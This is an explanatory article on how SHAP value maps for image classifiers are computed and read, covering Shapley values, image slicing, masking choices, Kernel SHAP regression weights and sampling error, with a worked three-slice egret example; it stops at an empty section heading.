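# SHAP value maps for image classifiers: how slices of an image receive their values, and how to read the result

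## What a SHAP value map is and where it came from

A SHAP value map is a coloured overlay on a picture that shows how much each part of the picture raised or lowered an image classifier's score for one class. SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models too complicated to follow step by step.

*Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, an official tutorial for the open-source Python library shap, uses a photograph of a bird as its example. The classifier, ResNet50, is a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. It ranks American egret, crane, heron and flamingo as the most probable classes for this photograph, and shap produces one map for each. Each map shows the bird overlaid with red patches where part of the picture raised that class's score and blue patches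 where it lowered the score. The tutorial attributes the egret classification to a "bump" over the bird's neck.

### Classes, scores and slices

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one number for each class it can choose from. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, restrict those numbers to the range from 0 to 1, so that in the usual case they form a set of probabilities. Neural networks for images generally get there in two stages. The last layer gives every class a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, negative ones included. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For a class c with logit $z_c$ the probability is

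$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0 come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third logit now rises, the first two probabilities fall, although the first two logits have not changed. SHAP values can divide up either a logit or a probability, so a reader of a map needs to know which of the two its maker chose.

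The top-k classes are the k classes that score highest on the intact image. In the bird example, k is 4, and the other 996 classes get no map as a matter of convenience. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that one usually explains the predicted class but can explain the prediction with respect to any other class.

A slice is a connected part of the image that the explainer hides or shows as one unit. Papers also call it a segment, a superpixel or a region, and it is unrelated to the slices of a medical scan. Explainers use slices because an image has too many pixels to calculate an exact SHAP value for each one. According to *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), the exact calculation becomes infeasible for images with hundreds or thousands of separate features, and a photograph at ResNet50's standard input size has about 50,000 pixels.

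A mask is a list of which slices are visible and which are hidden in one altered copy of the image. For a picture cut into 50 slices, it is a row of 50 ones and zeros. An ordinary classifier cannot accept a picture with holes in it, so each hidden slice has to be filled with something else, called the replacement. The image masker in the shap library offers a fixed value (such as grey), a blur, or inpainting, which SHAP's reference page describes as filling in the masked parts of the image. The bird tutorial uses inpainting for a first, quick set of maps and a blur for a second, more detailed set.

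The base value is the model's score for a class when every slice is hidden. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that gave SHAP its name, defines it as the prediction one would expect without knowing anything about the input. An image explainer usually only approximates this by running the model on a single picture in which every slice has been replaced. The base value therefore depends on what replaces the slices. A blurred bird may well score higher for "American egret" than a plain grey rectangle.

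### From photograph to map in six steps

1. Cut the photograph into slices. Some explainers fix the slices beforehand by following colours and edges. The shap library's default method starts from the whole picture and keeps halving rectangles.
2. Hide some of the slices. The explainer draws up many masks and makes one altered copy of the photograph for each of them, with the replacement covering whatever the mask marks as hidden.
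3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores. One run returns the scores of all 1,000 classes, so the same runs can serve all four of the bird's maps. The tutorial allows 100 runs for its quick version and 5,000 for the detailed one.
4. Average the effect of each slice. The basic comparison is between two copies that differ in a single slice, and the explainer needs the average of such differences over many arrangements of the other slices. (Some explainers reach that average by regression, without forming the pairs.) The result is the slice's SHAP value for that class.
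5. Colour each slice by its value: red for positive, blue for negative, pale for values near zero.
6. Read the maps. Red over the neck on the egret map means that the neck, on average over those arrangements, did more for the egret score than the replacement did.

The fourth step relates the total of the SHAP values to the change in the score. Suppose the egret score is 0.02 with every slice hidden and 0.62 on the intact photograph. The SHAP values on the egret map, including the negative ones, then add up to the difference, 0.60.

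These steps do not require access to the classifier's weights or layers. The explainer treats the model as a black box, feeding in pictures and collecting scores. SHAP's reference page for the Partition explainer, the library's default for images, describes a method for explaining "the output of any function". Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued that such a method is practical because users do not have to learn a new kind of explanation when a better model of a different type replaces the old one.

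A SHAP value map concerns one image, so four maps of one bird do not describe how ResNet50 recognises egrets in general. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the same point about LIME, an earlier method that also hides parts of an image. Features that matter around one input may not matter for the model as a whole, and vice versa. The paper also gives an example of something slices cannot express. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", showing or hiding patches will not explain the label, because the tint covers the whole picture.

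### Why one removal is not enough

A slice's SHAP value is a weighted average of how much the probability changes when that slice is removed, taken over every combination of the other slices being visible or hidden. With ten slices, the other nine can be visible or hidden in 512 combinations, and each combination yields its own difference for the tenth. People often shorten the procedure to "remove a slice and see how the probability moves", but this describes only the difference between the full photograph and the photograph without that slice, which carries a tenth of the total weight. The phrase is a fair description of a simpler technique, the sliding patch, which covers one square of the image at a time. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) discusses the sliding patch alongside LIME, which covers random sets of slices.

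Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a simple example to show what goes wrong when a test removes only one input at a time. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still 1, because the remaining 1 is enough to determine it. The test would therefore make it look as if neither value affects the result.

When both values are covered, three of the four possible pairs make the statement true, so the best guess for the result is a probability of 3/4. Uncovering either value first raises it to 1, and uncovering the other then adds nothing. Each value comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half of the 1/4 increase, which is 1/8. The two shares add up to the full increase.

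Images often contain this kind of redundancy. In a photograph of two egrets, covering either bird may leave the egret score almost unchanged. The single-removal test makes the opposite error when two slices affect the score only in combination. Covering either one removes the whole effect, so the test gives each of them full credit for it. Lundberg and Lee give the same warning about their diagram of SHAP values, which shows the features being revealed in a single order. Unless the model is linear and the features are independent, the order changes the values, so SHAP averages over all orders.

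### From shared payoffs to coloured photographs

The averaging rule dates from 1953, long before the classifiers, when the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide what a group of people earn together. Some members contribute more than others, and what a person adds depends on who has already joined. An engineer, for example, may add little to a firm without a factory and a great deal to a firm with one. Shapley's rule pays each member the average of what he or she adds. Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". According to Hart (2008), *Shapley Value*, it became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics.

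When the rule is applied to a classifier, the pieces of the input are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing this idea for single predictions. Their inputs were lists of named features, not images. Their paper opens with a Titanic passenger to whom a simple model gives a 67% chance of survival, against 32% for passengers in general. The model's estimate is higher because she was a woman, although her third-class ticket lowered it. Their 2009 version of the method retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 version leaves the classifier unchanged, replaces the ignored features with other possible values, and uses only a sample of the orders because the full number grows too large to work through.

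The use of slices came from LIME, which doesn't use game theory. Ribeiro and colleagues cut an image into superpixels, greyed out random sets of them, and fitted a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. They explained each class separately, with a picture of the superpixels that supported it. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The fretboard turned out to be why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Explaining one Inception prediction took around ten minutes. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* reports that LIME uses 50 slices and 1,000 altered copies by default. Those copies are a very small sample of the roughly $10^{15}$ masks possible with 50 slices. How best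 to cut the image remains an open problem for LIME. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways to cut images of documents.

Lundberg and Lee sketched the link between LIME and Shapley's rule in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and developed it in a paper of 2017. There they observed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that only the Shapley values give an explanation of this form that satisfies three conditions at once, one of which is that the numbers must add up to the model's output. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb and can break these conditions. They proposed an estimator, Kernel SHAP, that keeps LIME's regression but replaces the weights. Their test on images used handwritten digits and the same colours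 as today's maps: red for areas that increase the probability of a class and blue for areas that decrease it.

The proof establishes a unique set of values only for a given way of turning a mask into an altered input. Two analysts can both compute exact Shapley values and still get different maps if they cut the bird image into different slices, or if one paints the hidden slices grey and the other blurs them.

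SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record working versions of a Deep explainer and a Gradient explainer in July 2018. Both use gradients to trace a score back through the layers of a neural network instead of hiding slices, so they are a different procedure under the same name. The Partition explainer, which produced the bird's four maps, appeared as an early test version in August 2019 and in a new form on 27 August 2020. It is the default for text and images, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer*. LIME keeps the slices it starts with, even if they cut across the object, whereas the Partition explainer keeps splitting the regions that seem to matter until it reaches its limit on model runs. Rashid and colleagues credit it with pioneering such nested groups of pixels for images, but they object that its straight cuts ignore the outlines of objects in the photograph.

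## Averaging over removals: the Shapley value of a slice

Kernel SHAP and the Partition explainer build on the same calculation, which starts from the model's score for each possible set of visible slices.

### The value function and the formula

For one photograph and one class, let N be the set of all slices and n the number of slices. A coalition S is any set of slices left visible together. The value function v(S) is the model's score for the chosen class when only the slices in S are visible and the replacement covers the others. So v(N) is the score of the intact photograph, and v(∅), the score with every slice covered, is the base value. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) defines v this way, with the logit as the score. It keeps the class fixed for every coalition, whatever label the model would give the masked photograph, so an egret map uses egret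 scores even from copies that the model classifies as a crane.

The marginal contribution of slice i to a coalition S that does not contain it is

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

This is the difference in score between two copies of the photograph that are identical except for slice i. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero because a group with no members earns nothing, whereas a classifier gives "egret" some score even for a blank picture. This mismatch is harmless because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, one can subtract v(∅) from every score, which sets the empty group's value to zero without changing any of the differences.

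The Shapley value of slice i is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions to every coalition that does not contain it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here |S| is the number of slices in S, and n! is the number of orders in which we can reveal n slices one by one. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the slices in S come before i. The slices in S can come in |S|! orders, and the remaining slices can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So the formula gives the average change in the score when slice i appears, if we reveal the slices in a random order.

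Each coalition size has the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size, so individual coalitions can have different weights. With ten slices, there are ten possible sizes, from zero to nine, and each has a total weight of a tenth. Removing one slice from the full photograph counts for a tenth because only one coalition has size nine, whereas each of the 126 coalitions of size four has a weight of 1/1,260.

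### A worked example with three slices

Suppose the photograph of an egret consists of three slices: the head (H), the body (B) and the water (W). The invented numbers below are the model's egret probabilities for each coalition.

| Visible slices | none | H | B | W | H, B | H, W | B, W | H, B, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egret probability | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

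Three slices can be added in six orders. In the order head, body, water, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.50, then 0.80, then 0.90, so the head adds 0.48, the body 0.30 and the water 0.10. The same subtraction gives the contributions in the other five orders.

| Order of revealing | Head adds | Body adds | Water adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, B, W | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| H, W, B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
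| B, H, W | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| B, W, H | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| W, H, B | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| W, B, H | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.453 | 0.343 | 0.083 | 0.88 |

The bottom row holds the Shapley values. They add up to 0.88 before rounding, because every order starts at the base value of 0.02 and ends at the full score of 0.90.

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For n = 3 the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one slice and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The head's value is

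$$\phi_H = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.48) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.56) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) = 0.453$$

The 0.48 is what the head adds to a blank picture. The next two numbers are what it adds to the body alone and to the water alone, and the last is what it adds to the body and water together.

### Comparison with removing one slice at a time

The single-removal test, also called occlusion, puts each slice back before hiding the next. Hiding the head lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, a drop of 0.40. Hiding the body lowers it by 0.28, and hiding the water lowers it by 0.10. These drops add up to 0.78, which is 0.10 less than the full rise of 0.88.

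The missing 0.10 can be found by hiding the slices one after another without putting any back. Hiding the head first lowers the probability by 0.40, as before. Hiding the body next lowers it from 0.50 to 0.06, a fall of 0.44, compared with 0.28 when only the body was hidden. The difference is 0.16 because the head, while visible, made up for that much of the loss of the body. Hiding the water last lowers the probability by only 0.04, compared with 0.10 when only the water was hidden, because water adds little to the egret score when no bird is visible. The body's figure has risen by 0.16 and the water's has fallen by 0.06, which accounts for the missing 0.10.

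So occlusion does not understate every slice. It gives the head and the body less than their Shapley values and the water slightly more.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, place both rules in a larger family. They describe 26 explanation methods in terms of three choices: how to remove a feature, which output of the model to follow, and how to turn the results into one number per feature. Occlusion and the Shapley value can share the first two choices and differ only in the third. One alternative is to reveal each slice on its own against a blank picture. Another is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power and gives every coalition the same weight, regardless of its size. On the egret example the four rules give these results:

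| Rule | Head | Body | Water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.453 | 0.343 | 0.083 | 0.88 |
| Hide one slice of the intact photograph | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Reveal one slice of the blank picture | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Two of the sums equal the intact photograph's score only by coincidence. All four rules agree that the head matters most and the water least, and any of them would be reasonable for three slices in an example this mild. Occlusion also takes far less computation, since it needs one run for each slice plus one for the intact photograph, whereas the exact Shapley values need a run for every coalition. Covert and colleagues object to occlusion because of the problem of the two egrets, where each bird can get a value near zero although the pair is important.

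However, averaging can hide how a region affects the score of the intact image. Nagarajan and colleagues study what they call contextual distractors, regions that lower the class score when added to the rest of the intact image. Occlusion would give such a region a negative value, but its Shapley value can still be positive if the region raises the score when little else is visible. They trained a ResNet-50 on dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog picture and on 30% of the cat pictures. On cat pictures, the marker raised the cat logit when little of the cat was visible but lowered it when much of it was.

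They found the same reversal in ordinary photographs. For a picture of a stove with a fire burning on it, one masked copy without the fire had a stove logit of 9.00, and adding the fire brought it down to 7.80. The fire's patches nevertheless received Shapley values of 3.60 in total. The paper's preferred rule, the least core, gave them 0.85. (The least core divides up the score so that no coalition's share falls further short of what the coalition scores alone than it has to.)

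These cases show that the reversal happens in real classifiers, but not how often, because the paper kept only regions whose effect changed sign in this way. The fire's Shapley value is still correct, but it is an average over all amounts of context. A reader can measure the fire's effect in the complete picture by hiding only the fire and seeing how the classifier's output changes.

### Four axioms

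The usual argument for choosing the Shapley value over other rules is axiomatic. Four conditions seem reasonable for any rule that divides a score among slices, and the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four for every possible value function.

- Efficiency: the values of all the slices add up to the score of the intact photograph minus the base value.
- Symmetry: if two slices add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
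- Null player (also called dummy): a slice that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, each slice's value for it is the same weighted sum of its values for those two. *Asymmetric Shapley values* applies this to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

The proof of uniqueness starts by writing the value function as a sum of bonuses and penalties, one for each group of slices, that take effect only when the whole group is visible. Slices outside a group are null players for its bonus or penalty and get no share of it. The group's members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to the full amount. Each bonus or penalty can therefore be divided in only one way, and by linearity a slice's value is the sum of its shares. In the egret example, the head alone adds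 0.48. Head and body together have a penalty of 0.08, because they reach 0.80 while their separate effects add up to 0.88. Head and water together have a bonus of 0.08, and all three slices together have a further penalty of 0.08. The head therefore gets 0.48 − 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.027, which is 0.453 again.

According to Covert and colleagues, occlusion, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value all satisfy symmetry, null player and linearity, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. The choice therefore depends largely on whether one wants the slices' values to add up to the rise from the base value to the final score. There is a decent case for wanting this in a coloured map, since a reader can then treat the map as a complete account of that rise.

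Symmetry is just as necessary. Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three conditions were enough without it, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, a rule that always reveals the features in one fixed order. For the egret, such a rule could take the first row of the table of orders and give the head 0.48, the body 0.30 and the water 0.10. These values add up to 0.88, and the rule satisfies Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition, under which a slice's value must not fall if the model changes so that the slice adds at least as much as before to every coalition. Yet the values are not the Shapley values. The counterexample is sound, but the older theorem still holds because it includes symmetry.

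Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, object that the axioms suit images badly. They argue that two pixels almost never add the same amount to every coalition, since their effect depends on where they are, so the symmetry axiom almost never applies. That seems right, but it makes the axiom rarely useful rather than false. Their objection to the null player axiom is weaker. The axiom covers only pixels that add nothing to any coalition, but they apply it to a region in which no single pixel matters as long as its neighbours are present, and conclude that it wrongly gives every pixel there a value near zero. If every pixel in the region added nothing to any coalition, revealing the region pixel by pixel would never change the score, so the region would not matter either. Their example therefore shows a failure of occlusion, not of the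 axiom. They propose stating both axioms for groups of pixels, which leads to Owen values, the variant behind the Partition explainer.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms assume a value function that someone has already defined, as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes. For an image, defining it means choosing the slices, what replaces a removed slice, and which model output to use.

Take the slices first. Suppose the explainer treats the head and the body as a single slice, the bird. The model and the scores stay the same, but now there are only two orders. The bird adds 0.78 if it comes first and 0.84 if it comes second, so its value is 0.81, and the water gets 0.07. In the three-slice version the head and body had 0.797 between them and the water had 0.083. The water has lost about a sixth of its value because someone drew one line fewer on the bird. (The Banzhaf value does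 not have this problem when two slices merge. The bird would get 0.81, exactly the sum of 0.46 and 0.35.)

The output matters more in this example. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) discusses the choice of output for logit and probit models, two standard statistical models whose output can be a probability, its log-odds or a yes-or-no decision. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. The water receives 9% of the egret's total on the probability scale and 13% when all eight probabilities are converted to log-odds. If the output is instead a decision, equal to 1 when the probability of "egret" is above 0.70 and 0 otherwise, only the two coalitions with both head and body produce a 1. The head and the body then get one half each and the water gets nothing. All three results are exact Shapley values for the same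 model and photograph, and they differ only because the output differs.

Sundararajan and Najmi examine the choice of replacement. They write that people justify using Shapley values by citing the uniqueness theorem, but that the many ways to define v give such different results that they end up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". People who cite the theorem want to know about the model, but the theorem is only about v.

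"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" concentrates on two definitions of v. The first, Baseline Shapley, replaces each hidden feature with its value in one fixed alternative input, the baseline. Painting hidden slices grey is one example. The second comes from Lundberg and Lee's paper, where v(S) is the average prediction over inputs that agree with the original on the features in S. This sounds more principled because it avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model returns the square of y and ignores x. If x equals 5 only in the rare cases where y also equals 5, then learning that x is 5 reveals y, and the two features share the credit equally. The null player condition still holds for v, because knowing x changes v, but it fails for the model, which never uses x.

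The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the ten features. The second definition still gave nonzero values to those seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. They point out that a fairness auditor might therefore conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not.

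The second definition has an even more basic problem with photographs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of an input's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, revealing any one feature identifies the input, so all the features get equal values. Two photographs almost never share a slice pixel for pixel, so this definition, taken literally and with the training pictures as the data, would colour a training photograph of an egret evenly.

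"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proposes Baseline Shapley and proves that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself. The usual four axioms don't single out one rule when a feature, such as brightness, can change gradually and is not simply present or absent. Integrated Gradients, for instance, satisfies the four axioms, as Baseline Shapley does. It moves all the features from the baseline to their actual values at the same time and adds up the effects along the way. If a model outputs the cube of the sum of two features, with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients feeds the model darker versions of the photograph, and Baseline Shapley feeds it photographs with black patches, which the paper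 considers likely to be less realistic.

Even this theorem takes the baseline as given. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that this makes the values comparative rather than arbitrary. Shapley values explain why the model gave this input its score in contrast to some reference input, and changing the reference changes the question. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest, the sensible comparison is with essays that got an A−, not with every essay. Sundararajan and Najmi defend baselines in a similar way. For a rejected loan applicant, one can pick a baseline with the same age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

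Merrick and Taly tested this on a model that scores loan applications. They took a high-income applicant whom the model had rejected with a score of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a value of 0.00. When they used only accepted applications, the values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These values are small, but the total to be explained was only about 0.23. Someone who saw only the first set would have thought the three features played no part in the rejection.

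Even with this reply, Sundararajan and Najmi's main point holds, since the axioms do not single out one correct map of a photograph. Merrick and Taly themselves conclude that axiomatic guarantees do not ensure a relevant explanation. But each map still has a definite meaning if its maker states what was compared. For example, "The head contributed 0.453" is incomplete until it is expanded to "The head contributed 0.453 to the rise in egret probability from a fully blurred copy to the photograph, with the picture cut into head, body and water", which someone else can check.

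Averaging over many references does not solve the problem of choosing one, because the average can hide differences between the separate comparisons. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average value of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest value of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its value was strongly positive against some reference hours and strongly negative against others, and these nearly cancelled out. A map made with a single grey or blurred replacement avoids this cancelling, but it shows only the comparison with that replacement.

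## Fixed slices and Kernel SHAP

Exact Shapley values for a photograph cut into 50 slices would require $2^{50}$ runs of the model, which would take more than 35,000 years at 1,000 runs per second. Kernel SHAP uses a small sample of the masks instead. In the usual version for images, the user cuts the photograph before running the model, and the slices stay the same throughout.

An older example in the shap library's documentation does this for VGG16, another network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet classes. It cuts a picture into about 50 slices. Each mask is a vector of ones and zeros, with one entry per slice. A short function paints over every slice marked with a zero, and VGG16 scores the altered copy. The example allows 1,000 runs, about one for every trillion possible masks.

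Kernel SHAP uses only masks and scores, so it works with any way of cutting the image. DIANNA's *kernelshap_image*, a reference page for a Python package based on shap's code, lists separate functions for cutting the image, masking it and running the model.

### Cutting the image

The VGG16 example cuts its picture with SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering, which groups pixels that are near each other and similar in colour. SLIC starts with a chosen number of centres spread evenly over the picture. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. The usual measure of distance between a pixel and a centre is

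$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{g}\right)^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, g is the original spacing between centres, and m is a setting called compactness. In a picture of 50,000 pixels with 50 centres, the spacing is about 32 pixels. If m is 10, lying 32 pixels away from a centre counts as much as differing from it by 10 units of colour. If m is 30, it counts as much as 30 units. High compactness therefore makes the slices nearly square, while low compactness lets them follow the outline of a white neck against dark water.

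The user also chooses the number of slices and the amount of smoothing. Smoothing blurs the copy of the picture that SLIC works on, so that feathers and ripples do not give the slices ragged edges. This changes only the slice borders, and the model still receives the sharp picture. DIANNA's defaults are 100 slices, a compactness of 10 and no smoothing.

The number of slices SLIC returns can differ from the number requested. According to DIANNA, the requested number is a maximum, but *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (Ortiz and Boquien, 2025) set a limit of 943 and got 1,058. Counting the slices is therefore safer than relying on the setting.

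SLIC has trouble separating an object from a background of the same colour. Between a white egret and a white sky, for example, position alone determines the border. In images without colour, SLIC can use only brightness and position. *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) applied it to such images with 100 slices and a compactness of 10.

The simplest alternative is a grid of equal rectangles, which ignores the content of the picture and cuts through objects. Quickshift uses colour and position, as SLIC does, but forms clusters where similar pixels are densely concentrated. The user sets the scale of the clusters, not their number. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes quickshift as LIME's default. Xplique, another Python toolkit, also uses it by default for Kernel SHAP, and its *Kernel Shap* page warns that the choice of slices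 strongly affects the quality of the explanation. *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques* prefers SLIC because quickshift tends to make larger regions that can miss fine details, although this depends on the settings.

Segment Anything, a neural network that Meta released in 2023, outlines whole objects and their parts. Its masks can follow an egret's outline more closely than colour clustering does. But the masks can overlap or leave pixels uncovered, so the user has to convert them into slices that cover every pixel exactly once. An outline that looks right to a person also may not match the parts of the picture that affect the classifier.

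### The weighted regression

Kernel SHAP gives each slice a number and looks for the set of numbers that best predicts the scores of the masked pictures. The predicted score of a mask is the base value plus the numbers of its visible slices. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, write the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum of squared errors. In the notation used for the egret, it is

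$$\sum_{S} \pi(s)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

Here s is the number of visible slices, $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of masks with that many visible slices, and the sum leaves out the empty mask and the full one. For those two masks the weight formula would divide by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the regression has to match their scores exactly. This gives two constraints:

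$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

A program can satisfy the second constraint by fitting the values of all the slices except one and finding the last value by subtraction. It can also include both masks in the fit with a very large weight. Pelegrina and colleagues suggest a weight of one million for their own method, which has the same constraint.

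In the egret example, which has three slices, the formula gives each of the six remaining masks a weight of 1/3. The best-fitting numbers are 0.453 for the head, 0.343 for the body and 0.083 for the water.

| Visible slices | H | B | W | H, B | H, W | B, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Predicted score | 0.473 | 0.363 | 0.103 | 0.817 | 0.557 | 0.447 |
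| Actual minus predicted | 0.027 | 0.037 | −0.043 | −0.017 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

None of the predictions matches its score, because a sum of three separate effects cannot reproduce the bonuses and penalties for combinations. The three numbers are still the exact Shapley values, so if the regression includes all the masks, a poor fit does not mean the values are wrong.

With 50 slices, the weights differ enormously:

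| Visible slices | Number of masks | Weight of each mask | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.12 |
| 25 | about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.08 |

The weights are symmetric, so a mask with 49 visible slices has the same weight as a mask with one. Together, the 100 masks that show only one slice or hide only one have about 23% of the total weight.

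This looks odd at first, because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. We can see why the regression needs unequal weights by rearranging that formula. For each mask size s, let $A_s$ be the average score of the masks that show slice i, and $B_s$ the average score of the masks that hide it. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[v(N) - v(\varnothing) + \sum_{s=1}^{n-1}(A_s - B_s)\Bigr]$$

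For the egret's head, the difference is 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.27 when one slice is visible and 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 when two are visible. Adding both differences to the full rise of 0.88 and dividing by three gives 0.453 again.

Each size counts equally in this sum, but an unweighted regression would favour the middle sizes for two reasons. First, they contain far more masks, which dividing by $\binom{n}{s}$ corrects. Second, their masks are split more evenly between those that show a given slice and those that hide it. With 25 of the 50 slices visible, half of the masks show the given slice, but with only one visible, one mask in 50 does. A more uneven split has less influence on the regression, in proportion to s(n − s), and dividing by s(n − s) corrects for this.

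### Sampling error

With 1,000 runs for 50 slices, the estimator can include all 100 masks that show only one slice or hide only one. Another 2,450 masks show only two slices or hide only two, which is more than the remaining budget, so the estimator draws its other 900 or so masks at random from all the remaining sizes. Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian Computing Center, calls the shap library's default method "semi-deterministic" for this reason.

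A different random draw of masks gives slightly different SHAP values. In the egret table, the prediction errors balance out across the six masks and leave the three values unchanged. If the regression received only four of those masks, the errors would shift the values. With 50 slices, the regression lacks nearly every mask. The random error generally shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. Pelegrina and colleagues know of no guaranteed limit on the error of estimators that use this kind of regression.

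Repeating the whole estimate with a different random seed, but the same photograph, slices and settings, tests how reliable the values are. Adding them up doesn't, because the constraint forces them to sum to the full rise even when each is badly off. Suppose five repeats give values of 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 for the neck, and 0.01, −0.02, 0.00, 0.02 and −0.01 for a patch of sky. The neck is red every time, but the sky changes colour between repeats, so its colour on any single map is meaningless.

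*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* used such repeats to test LIME, which draws random masks in a similar way. The paper compared how repeated runs ranked the slices of scanned documents, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical rankings. The correlation averaged 0.79 for SLIC and 0.43 for quickshift. Agreement improved as the number of masked copies rose from 100 to 8,000, but more slowly when there were more slices.

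The automatic setting barely adjusts for this. According to SHAP's documentation, it uses 2n + 2,048 runs for n slices, or 2,148 for 50 slices and only 2,448 for 200. That is enough to run every mask for up to 11 slices. According to *Kernel SHAP*, the R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features by default. With more features, it combines exact calculations with paired sampling, which uses each random mask together with its opposite so that some of the error cancels out.

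Repeating the run may not reveal an error caused by dropping slices. Kernel SHAP's L1 regularisation option keeps some features and sets the values of the others to zero. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to a related implementation, lists a setting that returns only ten feature effects. An older shap release note on NewReleases announced a plan to make ten the eventual default. On a map with 50 slices, this setting would leave 40 blank, whether or not they affected the score. Setting the option to 0 or False turns it off, according to Seldon's guide. Anyone who sees many slices at exactly zero should check this option before concluding that the model ignores them.

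### Checking the estimate with 14 slices

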